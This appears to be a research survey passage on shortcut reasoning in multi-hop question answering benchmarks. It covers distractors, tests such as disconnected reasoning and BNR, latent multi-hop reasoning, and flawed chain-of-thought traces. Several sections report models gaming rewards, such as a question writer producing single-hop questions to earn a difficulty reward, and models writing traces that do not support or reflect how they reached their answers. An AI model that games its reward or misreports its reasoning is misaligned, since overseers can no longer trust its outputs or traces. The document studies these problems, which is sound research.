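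People lost only about five points without the missing paragraph, which is surprising if 27% of the questions needed it. Some people may have already known the missing fact. Others may have guessed, which works fairly often when only two or three cities are plausible. Min et al. mention that a model could also gain from such guesses, but they didn't measure this.

The one-paragraph model did much worse on comparison questions. Of these, 45% require both paragraphs, such as the question of whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. The model scored 54.46 on them, close to chance. Another 36% may require both, depending on the facts. If a question asks whether two things are both magazines, one paragraph is enough if it shows that one of them isn't. The model scored 56.16 on this group, and 70.54 on the 17% that can always be answered from one paragraph.

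### Reading one sentence, or nothing

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, independently reached a similar conclusion with a more restricted model. Their model compares each sentence with the question separately and picks the one most likely to contain the answer. It learns from final answers by maximum marginal likelihood, with sentences in place of paths, so a sentence that mentions the answer by coincidence counts as correct.

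The model picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. On SQuAD, where few questions need more than one hop, it did so for 88.0% of questions. One HotpotQA question asks where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The intended intermediate entity is the Oberoi Group, but the sentence "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi" shares so many words with the question that a model can find it directly.

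These percentages overstate how many questions the model could answer, because a sentence may contain several plausible answers. In a talk on the paper, Chen and Durrett reported that a version that had to give the answer itself scored 50.8 F1. A standard model that read all the text together scored 58.7, and the best system they listed scored 69.7.

They also tested WikiHop, a multiple-choice dataset whose questions each come with several documents. The sentence model found the answer's location for 66.1% of these questions. Another model, given only the question and the answer options, chose correctly 59.7% of the time. Three recently published systems that read the documents scored 56.0%, 62.8% and 64.8%. The options can give away the answer, as in a question that asks for a person's employer and lists only one organization.

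The answer format affects what a model can learn from. Chen and Durrett made HotpotQA multiple-choice by adding nine random entities from the paragraphs to each correct answer. A model without the paragraphs scored 68.0%, and one trained on the same options with the paragraphs scored 70.0%. The second model scored 76.0% when they instead trained it to locate the answer in the text and limited it to the ten options only afterward. Both training methods use only the final answer, but a model trained to locate the answer can't learn to rely on the list of options. The same change brought no gain on WikiHop.

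### What better distractors can repair

Min and colleagues tried to replace the weak distractors with stronger ones. For each question, they retrieved 50 Wikipedia paragraphs and kept the eight that the one-paragraph model ranked as most likely to contain the answer. In a stricter version, the new paragraphs also had to be about the same type of entity, such as a person, as the paragraphs needed to answer the question. They then chose new distractors for the training questions in the same way and retrained the model. The table gives F1 scores.

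| Distractors in the test | Trained with original distractors | Trained with adversarial distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| Adversarial | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| Adversarial, same entity type | 40.73 | 58.42 |

The new distractors cut the score by 20 points, and retraining recovered about 13 of them. The retrained model still read each paragraph alone, so it can't have learned to connect them and must have learned other shortcuts. Some were probably specific to the new distractors, since its score on the original ones fell by eight points. It may have learned, for example, to reject the kind of paragraph that had led the earlier model to wrong answers.

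If changing the distractors lowers a model's score, the change removed something the model relied on, but the questions may still be answerable with a single hop. A better check is to retrain a single-hop model on the new data and see whether it still fails.

Better distractors also can't fix every question. In the sample of 100, they could at most make the 35 questions with weak distractors multi-hop. The 34 with redundant evidence or a single hop would not change, because their shortcuts don't depend on the distractors.

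When Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue, they therefore filtered the questions and chose harder distractors. They tested the dataset with a one-paragraph model like those of 2019. Trained on about 20,000 questions from each dataset, the model scored 64.8 F1 on HotpotQA, 60.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. They also rebuilt MuSiQue without some of its safeguards, and compared the one-paragraph model with one that read all the paragraphs together.

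| Version of MuSiQue | One paragraph | All paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 32.0 | 42.3 |
| Ordinary Wikipedia distractors | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| No filter on the questions | 59.2 | 60.6 |
| Random split into training and test | 85.1 | 87.3 |

Dropping the question filter raised the one-paragraph score by 27 points, while using easier distractors raised it by 10. The filter may not account for all 27 points, because a language model worded the unfiltered questions and people worded the others. In the last row, parts of the test questions could also appear in training, so a model could answer from memory.

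The problem has returned in questions that language models write for each other. In *Dr. Free*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined Dr. Zero, a system in which one model writes questions from Wikipedia passages and earns a reward when they are difficult but solvable for another model. When they ran it with a small Qwen model, the question writer produced almost every question labelled multi-hop without searching, and 96.4% of the answers were in the passage it started from. Of 100 such questions they audited, 88 could be answered from a single piece of evidence.

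Their replacement starts from a chain of facts in a knowledge graph and rewards the question writer according to

g = ℓ(all passages) − the highest ℓ for any shortcut,

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that a fixed model gives to the right answer. The possible shortcuts are no text at all, the first passage, the results of one search, and each passage alone. A question earns this reward only if the full evidence helps more than every shortcut. The share answerable from a single piece of evidence fell to 5%. With the same kind of chains but the old reward for difficulty, it was still 51%, so building a question from a multi-hop chain was not enough.

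### When a shortcut is a legitimate way to answer

When a question has redundant evidence, a reader can sensibly skip the unnecessary steps and still answer correctly. Kaiser Ventures had one founder, so anyone who finds his name has answered the question and doesn't need to check his reputation in shipbuilding. Likewise, Mavi and colleagues point out that a question about who was US president when the Second World War began no longer needs two hops if one passage connects Franklin D. Roosevelt to both facts. Adding other paragraphs doesn't make these answers any less justified. The main risk is a question with a false premise. If the Kaiser question had described him as the father of modern aviation, a model using the shortcut would give the same name without detecting the mistake.

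The objection is much weaker for the bonobo question. "The only animal in these ten paragraphs" is a good clue only because of how the dataset's builders chose the paragraphs, and someone searching Wikipedia can't rely on it. Min and colleagues' model fell to a score of 38.40 when given paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, but much of that drop came from failing to retrieve the needed paragraphs. With 500 retrieved paragraphs plus the two needed ones, it scored 53.12, so many shortcuts still worked even among hundreds of distractors.

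*Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler, 2024) tested later language models with distractors that form a complete but wrong chain. One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, a hockey team, played their home games. One fake paragraph places the team's playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and another gives that arena 4,500 seats. A model that ignores the word "home" will answer 4,500.

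With these paragraphs added, F1 fell from 77.2 to 52.7 for GPT-3.5 and from 67.7 to 53.2 for Llama-2-70B. In the hardest version, with four fake paragraphs, GPT-3.5 lost 45% of its score and GPT-4 lost 14 points. People in a user study had no difficulty with such paragraphs. These models are now old, and the results don't show that they skipped a hop. Three of the five models in the main comparison lost more when the fake paragraphs formed a connected chain than when they were unrelated, which suggests that the models followed links between paragraphs but checked the details badly. Misleading documents that Yichen Jiang and Mohit Bansal designed in 2019 for earlier models did not lower the scores of the three language models that Bhuiya and colleagues tried them on, so distractors that expose shortcuts in one generation of models may not expose those in the next.

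Even a legitimate shortcut can be bad for training. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained small search agents on questions about fictional people, rewarding only the final answer. Some questions had several conditions, such as a friend with a particular hobby. When a condition was rare, an agent could find the right page at once by pasting the whole question into the search engine. The agents stopped breaking questions into steps and did worse on real multi-hop questions than agents trained on plain chains of hops. Questions with several conditions made up half of the training set, so having fewer plain chains to practice on may explain part of the difference.

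Qian and colleagues make a more direct comparison by changing only the question writer's reward. Agents trained on questions written to be difficult got 12.1% of MuSiQue answers exactly right, compared with 17.2% for agents trained on questions written to resist shortcuts. Both groups learned only from whether their final answers were correct.

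## Tests of whether a model used every hop

A model may still use every hop of a question that has a shortcut. Researchers test this by changing the model's input and checking whether its answer changes. They remove some of the evidence, ask about each hop separately, or remove the text so that the model must answer from memory. All of these tests are indirect, and each can misclassify both good and bad reasoning.

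### Splitting up the supporting facts

Suppose the question is which country became independent when the Cold War started. One passage dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another says that India became independent in 1947. A careful reader uses the year in one passage to choose the other. But if only one passage mentions the Cold War, and only one says when a country became independent, a model can find both by topic, answer "India", and point to the right two passages without comparing the years.

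Trivedi and colleagues, who later built MuSiQue, turned this idea into a test in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*. It works on any model, provided that the dataset marks the supporting facts:

1. Split the supporting facts F into two non-empty groups, F₁ and F₂.
2. Run the model on the text without F₂, and then on the text without F₁.
3. Combine the two outputs by a fixed rule that involves no further reasoning. For answers, keep the one in which the model had more confidence. For supporting facts, keep every fact that either run selected.

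If the combined output is right, the model meets the condition for disconnected reasoning on that question. In the example, the model without the Cold War passage still finds the only country that became independent and answers "India" with high confidence. Without the India passage, it has no good candidate, so its confidence is low. The rule therefore picks "India", although neither run had both facts.

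Two facts can be split into two groups in one way, three facts in three ways, and four facts in seven. The test covers every split and counts the question if any split works. Otherwise it would miss a model that connects two facts of a three-hop question properly and finds the third by topic.

Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet, a 2019 language model, on HotpotQA and then applied the test to it. They treated whole paragraphs as the facts because they found the sentence labels too noisy. For each question, they took the lower of the model's score on the full text and its score from the combined runs. A model therefore gets no disconnected-reasoning points for a question it gets wrong with the full text.

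XLNet's answer F1 was 71.9. Disconnected reasoning could account for 54.4 of those points, which leaves 17.5 to attribute to joining facts. An older and much simpler network scored 60.2, with roughly the same number of points left over. Nearly all of XLNet's 12-point advantage could therefore have come from better disconnected reasoning.

Two checks support the result. First, a little extra training on the reduced texts barely changed XLNet's scores, so the texts' unfamiliar look probably had little effect on them. Second, a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time and can't connect facts scored almost the same on the full texts as on the combined runs, as it should.

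The 17.5 points are only an estimate. XLNet may use the date of the Cold War when that date is provided, and otherwise choose the only newly independent country. The test would count that as disconnected reasoning, even though the model connected the facts when it had both. The test also penalizes a model that has memorized that the Cold War began in 1947 and combines that date with the passage about India, a weakness the paper acknowledges.

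### A set of facts without its connections

A model can pick out supporting facts by disconnected reasoning too. Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on texts that each included only one of the two needed paragraphs. When they combined its selections from the two runs, the F1 was 91.2 for supporting paragraphs and 75.7 for supporting sentences.

These high scores matter for the argument about intermediate labels because a model can match some labels without connecting the passages. In the Cold War example, the label would be a set of two passages, and a model that finds each by topic gets full marks. The label doesn't include the year 1947, which connects them. A sub-question with its answer, such as "When did the Cold War start?" and "1947", would add that connection.

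The XLNet model that scored 71.9 was trained on labels for supporting paragraphs and sentences as well as on answers, so its disconnected reasoning can't be the result of training on final answers alone. The labels didn't solve the problem, though the experiment doesn't show whether they helped a little, because it has no matching model trained without them.

The paper also proposes a harder task called a sufficiency test. The model receives three versions of each text, one with both supporting paragraphs and two that each lack one of them. It has to decide whether each version contains enough information to answer the question, and it gets credit for its answer only if all three decisions are right. The complete version also has one irrelevant paragraph removed, so that the model can't identify it by its length.

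In the example, the text without the Cold War passage still has a passage about another war, which began in 1950. A model that looks for each fact by topic may accept this passage as the missing half and classify the text as sufficient, whereas one that compares the years will detect that 1950 doesn't match India's 1947.

To measure how much a model could gain by disconnected reasoning, the researchers trained XLNet to do well that way. It scored 59.8 F1 on the original answer task and 40.7 on the new one, 19 points lower. The new task is therefore harder to cheat on, but far from cheat-proof. A model can still check separately for something about the Cold War and something about independence, and call the text sufficient if it finds both.

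Adding misleading documents, as Jiang and Bansal did in 2019, was less effective than the sufficiency test at limiting disconnected reasoning. XLNet could still use such reasoning to reach a joint score of 47 for answers and supporting sentences when the documents were added, compared with 36 under the sufficiency test and 33 with both.

### Asking about each hop separately

A simpler approach is to ask the model for the intermediate entity. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, tried this with three leading systems for HotpotQA. One question was in what year Guns N' Roses did a promo for the film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York detective. One system correctly answered 1999, but when asked which film that was, it chose *True Lies*, another Schwarzenegger film, described in one of the distractors, instead of *End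 of Days*. The system had probably found "1999" next to the name of the band.

To build the test, Tang and colleagues used a small model to split each question in two and a set of rules to identify the intermediate entity. Annotators then corrected the results and removed questions that didn't need several hops. This left 1,000 questions, each with two sub-questions. The second sub-question names the intermediate entity and has the same answer as the original question.

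When a system answered a multi-hop question correctly, it failed at least one of the sub-questions 49.8% to 60.4% of the time, as scored by exact match. With a looser rule that accepts near matches, such as "1986 to 2013" for "from 1986 to 2013", the failure rate was 38% to 49%.

The table breaks down the looser results by sub-question. The numbers in each row are percentages of the multi-hop questions that the system answered correctly.

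| System | Both sub-questions right | Only the first wrong | Only the second wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 51.1 | 23.1 | 16.7 | 9.1 |
| DecompRC | 61.6 | 22.3 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| CogQA | 61.1 | 24.7 | 9.1 | 5.1 |

The pattern that most suggests a skipped hop is a wrong answer to the first sub-question and a right answer to the second, as in the Schwarzenegger example. It accounts for 22% to 25% of correct answers to the original questions. The other failures are harder to explain by a skipped hop. The second sub-question should be easier than the original because it supplies the intermediate entity, yet DFGN got it wrong for about 26% of the questions it had answered correctly. The systems may have handled the new wording badly, which could also explain some of the failures on the first sub-question. The 22% to 25% may therefore overestimate how often the systems skipped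 a hop.

The test can also miss a skipped hop, because a model that answers a sub-question correctly may not take that step when it answers the full question. For example, it may be able to name *End of Days* when asked, but still answer the full question by finding "1999" next to the band's name.

### Answers from memory

A language model can answer many questions without being given a passage to read, because it learned the facts in training. Researchers call its reasoning latent if it answers without writing out any steps. Given the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the model may identify Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother, or it may have learned to associate the song with her directly, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

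Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the two hops inside the LLaMA-2 models. For the first hop, they changed the song in the prompt, for example from "Thriller" to "Superstition", and checked whether the model's internal state pointed more strongly to Stevie Wonder's name. For the second, they strengthened that signal and checked whether the model's predictions became more like those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

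The first check succeeded in about 70% of cases and the second in about 60%. Both succeeded in about 40%, compared with 25% by chance. This joint success rate varied widely by question type and exceeded 80% for some types. Larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second. Even when both checks succeed, the two-hop route may not have determined the answer, because the model can have several routes to it at once.

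In a follow-up later in 2024, the same five researchers tried to remove the shortcuts from the questions instead. One of their example questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If training documents often mention Johansson together with the United States, a model can give the right answer without working out the year. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training, along with questions that a model could guess.

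They then counted how often a model that knew both underlying facts answered the remaining questions correctly. The best models were right about 80% of the time when the intermediate entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. Models could therefore combine facts without writing out the intermediate step, but how often they did so depended heavily on the type of intermediate entity.

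The filter is the weak point of this method, because few outsiders can search all of a model's training data, and the corpora they can search may omit a relevant document. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by inventing the facts. They trained language models on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked in which city Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, training also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. They used the two-hop questions for the other 243 pairs as the test.

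The models learned the single facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues then tried two remedies on Llama 3 8B, and neither helped. One forced the model to store the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. These models are transformers, which process input layer by layer, so they can only use the first fact to look up the second if the facts are stored in that order. The other remedy added a training signal that pushed one of the model's internal states towards the intermediate entity, which amounts to an intermediate label for reasoning without written steps.

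But the same kind of training worked when the two facts appeared in one document, or when only one fact was invented. For example, after learning that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favorite language. Balesni et al. therefore warn that testing only invented facts would make models look less capable than they are, and that testing only familiar facts can make them look more capable.

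Newer models are better at multi-hop questions about real facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested models on questions that combine facts unlikely to appear together, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Each type of question has many possible answers, so guessing the most common one succeeds less than 5% of the time. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. On three-hop questions the scores were 3.9% and 34%, and on four-hop questions no model did much better than chance.

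Gemini's scores depend partly on the numbers from 1 to 300, which Greenblatt added after each question to give the model more computation without letting it write any reasoning. Without these numbers, the scores were 46% and 18%. Gemini 3 Pro also has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt suppressed it through the prompt and counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt puts the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%. More recently, Subramani (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* that GPT-6 Astra is much better at such questions than GPT-5.6 Sol, though it still fails on some of them.

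Models still have difficulty combining newly learned facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) includes questions such as when someone's friend has their birthday. For people held out of part of the training, models mostly failed these questions, even when the models could name the friend and give the friend's birthday.

The network's design may be part of the reason. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested transformers on questions whose intermediate entity had never appeared in a two-hop training example. A standard transformer and an ordinary looped transformer, which passes its input through the same layers more than once, both answered almost none of them correctly. Two versions of a new looped design, which passes the intermediate entity to the second loop as if it were an input word, answered almost all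 of them correctly.

Those two versions were trained only on final answers. In this small artificial setting, at least, a model didn't need intermediate labels to learn to join facts, as long as it had a good way to reuse the result of the first hop. When Zhang and Chen trained the new design to predict every word, as developers do with ordinary language models, its accuracy on these questions rose and then fell.

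### Removing the evidence for one hop

Memory also complicates tests that supply a text, because a capable model can fill in a missing fact by itself. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, measured how often recent models need the evidence for each hop. They gave a model a question with its full text, removed the evidence for one hop, and asked again. Then they restored it and did the same for the next hop. They call their measure the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR):

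BNR = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Hᵢ) Σₕ (1 − Dᵢₕ).

N is the number of questions that the model answers correctly with the full text, and Hᵢ is the number of hops in question i. Dᵢₕ is 1 if the model still answers question i correctly without the evidence for hop h, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model needs both hops of one question but only one of the three hops of another. The two questions score 1 and 1/3, so the BNR is their average, 2/3, or about 67%.

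Tao and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. The table shows the three models' average results in percent. The first three columns of numbers are accuracy. The last row uses the fake chains that Bhuiya and colleagues added to HotpotQA.

| Dataset | Full text | Without some irrelevant text | Without one hop's evidence | BNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 | 27.4 |
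| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 | 17.0 |
| HotpotQA with fake chains | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 | 48.9 |

Removing a similar amount of irrelevant text made almost no difference, so the drops in the third column come from losing the evidence rather than from shortening the text. But the drops are small. Even on MuSiQue, whose builders took the most care to block shortcuts, the models still found the answer after nearly three quarters of the deletions.

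Skipped hops alone cannot explain a BNR as low as the 16.6% on HotpotQA. If the models always skipped the first hop and found the answer in the second of the two needed paragraphs, they would fail whenever that paragraph's evidence was missing, and the BNR would be 50%. A BNR of 16.6% means they kept their right answer in at least two thirds of the cases where the evidence for the final hop was missing. They probably remembered many of these answers. They may have found others in sentences that the deletion left behind, or guessed them, since some of HotpotQA's comparison questions need only a yes or a no.

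### Rebuilding the questions

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions so that a model would need every hop. They replaced the people, places and works with fictional ones, so that a model couldn't rely on memorized answers. They also split some facts in two. For example, one sentence might list a manuscript called *Winter Letters* as entry E7 in an exhibition catalogue, and another might say that the Harbor Museum is displaying entry E7.

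Finally, they added complete chains that lead to wrong answers. In their example, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is on display at the Harbor Museum, and Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, on display at the West Museum. If the question is about the son's manuscript, a model that just looks for a manuscript in a museum finds two and has no way to choose between them.

On the rebuilt questions, the average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. The models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the questions correctly with the full text. The increase is almost the same among questions that a model got right in both versions, so it isn't only due to easy questions dropping out. About two thirds of the models' wrong answers were the end of one of the false chains.

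A smaller experiment with 73 questions separates the effects of these changes. The original questions had a BNR of 23.3%. Using fictional names and rewritten evidence raised it to 57.9% and lowered accuracy only from 94.9% to 93.0%. This fits the idea that many of the original answers came from memory, although rewriting the evidence may have removed other shortcuts too. Adding the false chains raised the BNR to 91.3% and lowered accuracy to 82.8%.

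Some of the failures behind the 94.4% are probably noise, because a model's answer can vary from run to run and Tao and colleagues ran each model only once per version of the text in most of the experiments. On the rebuilt questions, 7% to 10% of correct answers changed even when they removed irrelevant text. That is still far below the 94% that changed when they removed needed evidence.

### What a low rate can't explain

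A low BNR shows that the models didn't need the evidence for many hops, but not that they ignored that evidence when they had it. A model might follow every hop in the full text, then answer from memory when a passage is missing. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure concerns the answer and not the process that produced it. XLNet's result on HotpotQA has the same ambiguity.

A low BNR also doesn't show that training on final answers caused the problem. The three models' BNR more than tripled from the original MuSiQue questions to the rebuilt ones without any retraining, because the questions changed. If training had left the models unable to follow a chain, they should have failed most of the rebuilt questions, but they answered most of them correctly.

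The three models also differ in many ways and were all trained on far more than question-answer pairs, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of final-answer supervision. A test of that effect would need two copies of the same model, trained on the same questions, with intermediate labels for only one of them. The test questions would need to resemble the rebuilt ones, because both copies might have memorized the answers to the original MuSiQue questions and get a low BNR, even if the labels had made one of them much better at reasoning.

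## Written reasoning that does not support its correct answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can check this text, called a trace, step by step. A trace can be flawed in several ways, any of which can occur even when the answer is correct.

### Four properties of a trace

Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, define three properties of a reliable trace and distinguish them from a fourth:

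- Support: the evidence or the earlier steps support every step.
- Alignment: the trace pursues what the question asks.
- Closure: the statements in the trace, taken as true, establish the submitted answer.
- Causal faithfulness: the trace reflects what actually led the model to its answer.

Researchers often call a supported step "faithful", which is easy to confuse with the fourth property.

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) gives an example of a correct answer reached through reasoning that the passages do not fully support. The question asks for the main international airport in the city where the footballer Daniel Majstorović's team has its headquarters. The passages describe Stockholm Arlanda Airport and mention that Majstorović started out at the club IF Brommapojkarna, but none gives the club's location. Qwen3.5-27B added from memory that Bromma is a district of Stockholm and named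 the right airport.

Closure failed when Qwen3-8B was asked which film, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*, has the director who was born first. The model correctly wrote in its trace that Norman Jewison, born in 1926, directed *Moonstruck* and Nicole Holofcener, born in 1960, directed *Please Give*, so Jewison was born first. It then answered *Please Give*.

A trace can look perfect and still lack causal faithfulness. When answering the earlier question about the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model might recall the mother's name directly from the song title but still write out both hops.

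A spurious path in a knowledge graph violates only alignment. When an agent finds a film's genre through its directors, every link is in the graph and the genre follows from the links, but the question was about actors. The path also actually produced the answer, because the agent reached it by following those links. With written reasoning, a correct answer can come with any of the four failures, so an outcome reward can reinforce more kinds of bad reasoning than in a graph.

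### Right answers after an unsupported step

Pham and colleagues collected traces from ten models on MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and two sets of logic exam questions. Annotators checked every step in 437 of these traces against the supplied text. Of the traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. On the two multi-hop datasets, the share was 51.6%.

These numbers are the share of flawed traces that reach the right answer, so they don't measure how often a right answer comes with bad reasoning. The sample is also unusual because Pham et al. wanted a difficult test for model judges (language models that grade other models' output) and chose traces on which three such judges disagreed.

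Some of the flaws are also fairly harmless, because a model can correct itself. Under the rule in one exam question, it is fraud to sell an item you know is defective while telling the buyer it is sound. In the case to be judged, the seller knew very little about a bicycle's condition but said it worked well. Qwen3-8B first classified this as fraud, then wrote that the seller hadn't known about the defect, and chose the right option. The first step counts as unsupported, but the answer depends on the second. Pham and colleagues don't report how many of the right answers came from self-correction and how many from remembered facts.

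Another trace includes a written shortcut. The question depended on where the film director Mario Bava died. The model wrote that the passages didn't include this, then chose Rome, partly because the only Polish embassy in the passages was there. This is the same kind of clue as "the only animal in the ten paragraphs" in the bonobo question.

### Counting flawed traces behind right answers

The study by Chu and colleagues comes closer to measuring a base rate. They sampled 1,300 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and kept the 866 whose supplied text supports exactly one answer, which matches the reference. Three models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral 3 8B, answered each question with a written reasoning trace. Two annotators labelled each of the 2,598 responses, and a third settled their disagreements.

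Their main concern is what they call the local-global gap, in which every step is supported but the trace does not address the question or does not establish the answer. They found 145 such cases, or 7.0% of the responses whose steps were all supported. In 69 of these, the trace established the right answer but the model submitted a different one, as in the *Moonstruck* example. Another 51 traces were directed at the wrong target, and 25 ended before reaching an answer.

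The published totals also give a rough count of right answers with flawed traces. Some numbers in the last column are limits rather than exact values, because a few fully reliable traces may have ended in answers that the annotators marked wrong.

| All steps supported? | Aligned and closed? | Responses | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1,914 | at most 1,914 |
| Yes | No | 145 | 13 |
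| No | Yes | 371 | at least 172 |
| No | No | 168 | 15 |
| Total | | 2,598 | 2,114 |

At least 200 of the 2,114 right answers, or 9.5%, had a flawed trace. Most of these traces addressed the question and led to the answer but included an unsupported step. Only 13 responses combined a right answer with a local-global gap, so at most 0.5% of all responses exactly matched the profile of a spurious path in a graph. The other 132 responses with this gap had wrong answers, which an outcome reward would not reinforce.

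These low numbers come from general-purpose models that had all the necessary evidence. The numbers don't show how training on final answers affects a model's traces.

### Training the parts of a trace to fit together

Chu and colleagues also propose a training method, E-Closure, that uses complete traces and edited copies of them. Suppose the evidence says that a novel's author, Ada, was born in Paris, France, and the question asks for her country of birth. If an edited copy changes her birthplace to Berlin, Germany, the step about her birthplace should change with the evidence, and the answer should change with the trace. A second edit changes what the question asks for, and the trace should change to match.

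Let ℓ(z | u) be the average log-probability per word piece that the model gives to the output z after the input u, and let u′ and z′ be the edited versions. Training pushes both of these differences above 0.5:

ℓ(z | u) − ℓ(z′ | u) and ℓ(z′ | u′) − ℓ(z | u′).

A model that always ranks the same output higher can't satisfy both conditions. The method applies them to three links: from the evidence to the first step that depends on it, from the question to the trace, and from the trace to the answer. It also trains the model to write the correct original and edited traces.

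The table shows percentages averaged over the three datasets and three models. A trace is reliable if it has support, alignment and closure.

| Training | Right answers | Reliable traces | Local-global gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 79.8 | 70.0 | 5.4 |
| Imitating correct traces | 87.8 | 81.9 | 10.7 |
| Preferences between whole responses | 90.5 | 81.2 | 11.6 |
| E-Closure | 92.8 | 89.0 | 6.2 |

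Imitating correct traces made more traces reliable overall, but it also doubled the gap. Part of that increase comes from the definition, because a trace can only show the gap if all its steps have support, and training produced many more such traces. But the two Qwen models also got worse at alignment and closure on MuSiQue. The share of traces with both fell from 71.8% to 62.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 79.6% to 63.8% for Qwen3-32B, while Ministral's share hardly changed. Even from full written traces, which are about as detailed as intermediate labels get, a model can learn to write well-supported steps without learning to connect them to the question and the answer.

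GPT-5.6 Sol helped build the training data and graded these results, so its preferences may have influenced both. The comparison also does not include a model trained only on final answers.

### Search agents that pass over what they retrieve

A search agent can retrieve useful passages and then write nothing about them. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured this in several agents, including Search-R1, which learned to search from an outcome reward based on exact match. They checked three links in each trace. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether the reasoning after a search took the retrieved passages into account, and whether each query followed from the reasoning before it. They also checked whether the answer appeared word for word in the final block of reasoning.

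The table gives the results on HotpotQA for the versions with 7 billion parameters.

| Agent | Exact match | Reasoning uses passages | Query follows from reasoning | Answer appears in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.433 | 0.564 | 0.817 | 0.774 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 0.436 | 0.236 | 0.827 | 0.122 |
| ReSearch | 0.406 | 0.586 | 0.808 | 0.912 |
| DeSA | 0.424 | 0.160 | 0.256 | 0.485 |

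Search-R1's score of 0.564 covers all traces, including those with wrong answers, so it doesn't show what share of its right answers came from spurious reasoning. Suppose for simplicity that each trace received one judgement. Then 43.6% of traces would not use their passages, and 43.3% would have the right answer. These two groups might not overlap at all, or every right answer might come from a trace that didn't use its passages. Counting the spurious successes would require the score for right answers alone, which Zhou and colleagues don't report.

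The scores do show that exact match is a poor measure of a trace's quality. The second version of Search-R1 also received a reward for putting its trace in the required format. Its accuracy hardly changed, but its reasoning took the passages into account less than half as often. Zhou and colleagues found that this version often went straight from the retrieved passages to another query, and tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and had to answer.

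However, a low score doesn't prove that an agent ignored its passages. The passages remain in the agent's input, so it may reason well from them without writing that reasoning in the trace.

None of the three measures tests alignment, either. An agent could do well on all three even if it looked up the film's directors instead of its actors, as long as it discussed what it found and gave the resulting genre.

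### Rewarding the use of retrieved passages

Zhou and colleagues then added the first and third measures to Search-R1's reward. Their full version, called VERITAS, is

R = E + 0.05 × I + 0.02 × T,

where E is exact match, I scores whether the reasoning uses the passages, and T scores whether the answer appears in the final reasoning. Unlike a reward for retrieving annotated passages, this one needs no step labels from the dataset. To make I cheap enough for training, they trained a smaller model to reproduce 24,000 judgements by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

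They introduced the extra rewards gradually. For the first pass through the training data, the agent earned only E, and the weights on the other terms then rose over the next half pass. These are the averages over seven datasets, four of them multi-hop:

| Training reward | Exact match | Reasoning uses passages |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.431 | 0.608 |
| Exact match and format | 0.436 | 0.363 |
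| E and I, with I introduced later | 0.447 | 0.697 |
| E and I from the start | 0.433 | 0.766 |
| E, I and T, with I and T introduced later | 0.445 | 0.693 |

The version that added only I, and did so later, was the most accurate. Three further runs scored 0.442, 0.446 and 0.445, so the small improvement over 0.431 is probably real. Introducing I from the start increased use of the passages but barely improved accuracy. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the agent settled on a way to earn the reward before it had explored enough ways of answering.

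The results for individual datasets give little support to the idea that the agent became more accurate because it used its passages better. The largest gain in exact match was on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 0.381 to 0.423, but the score for using passages barely changed there, from 0.349 to 0.354. On Natural Questions, a set of mostly single-hop questions, the score for using passages rose from 0.762 to 0.933, while exact match rose by only 0.004.

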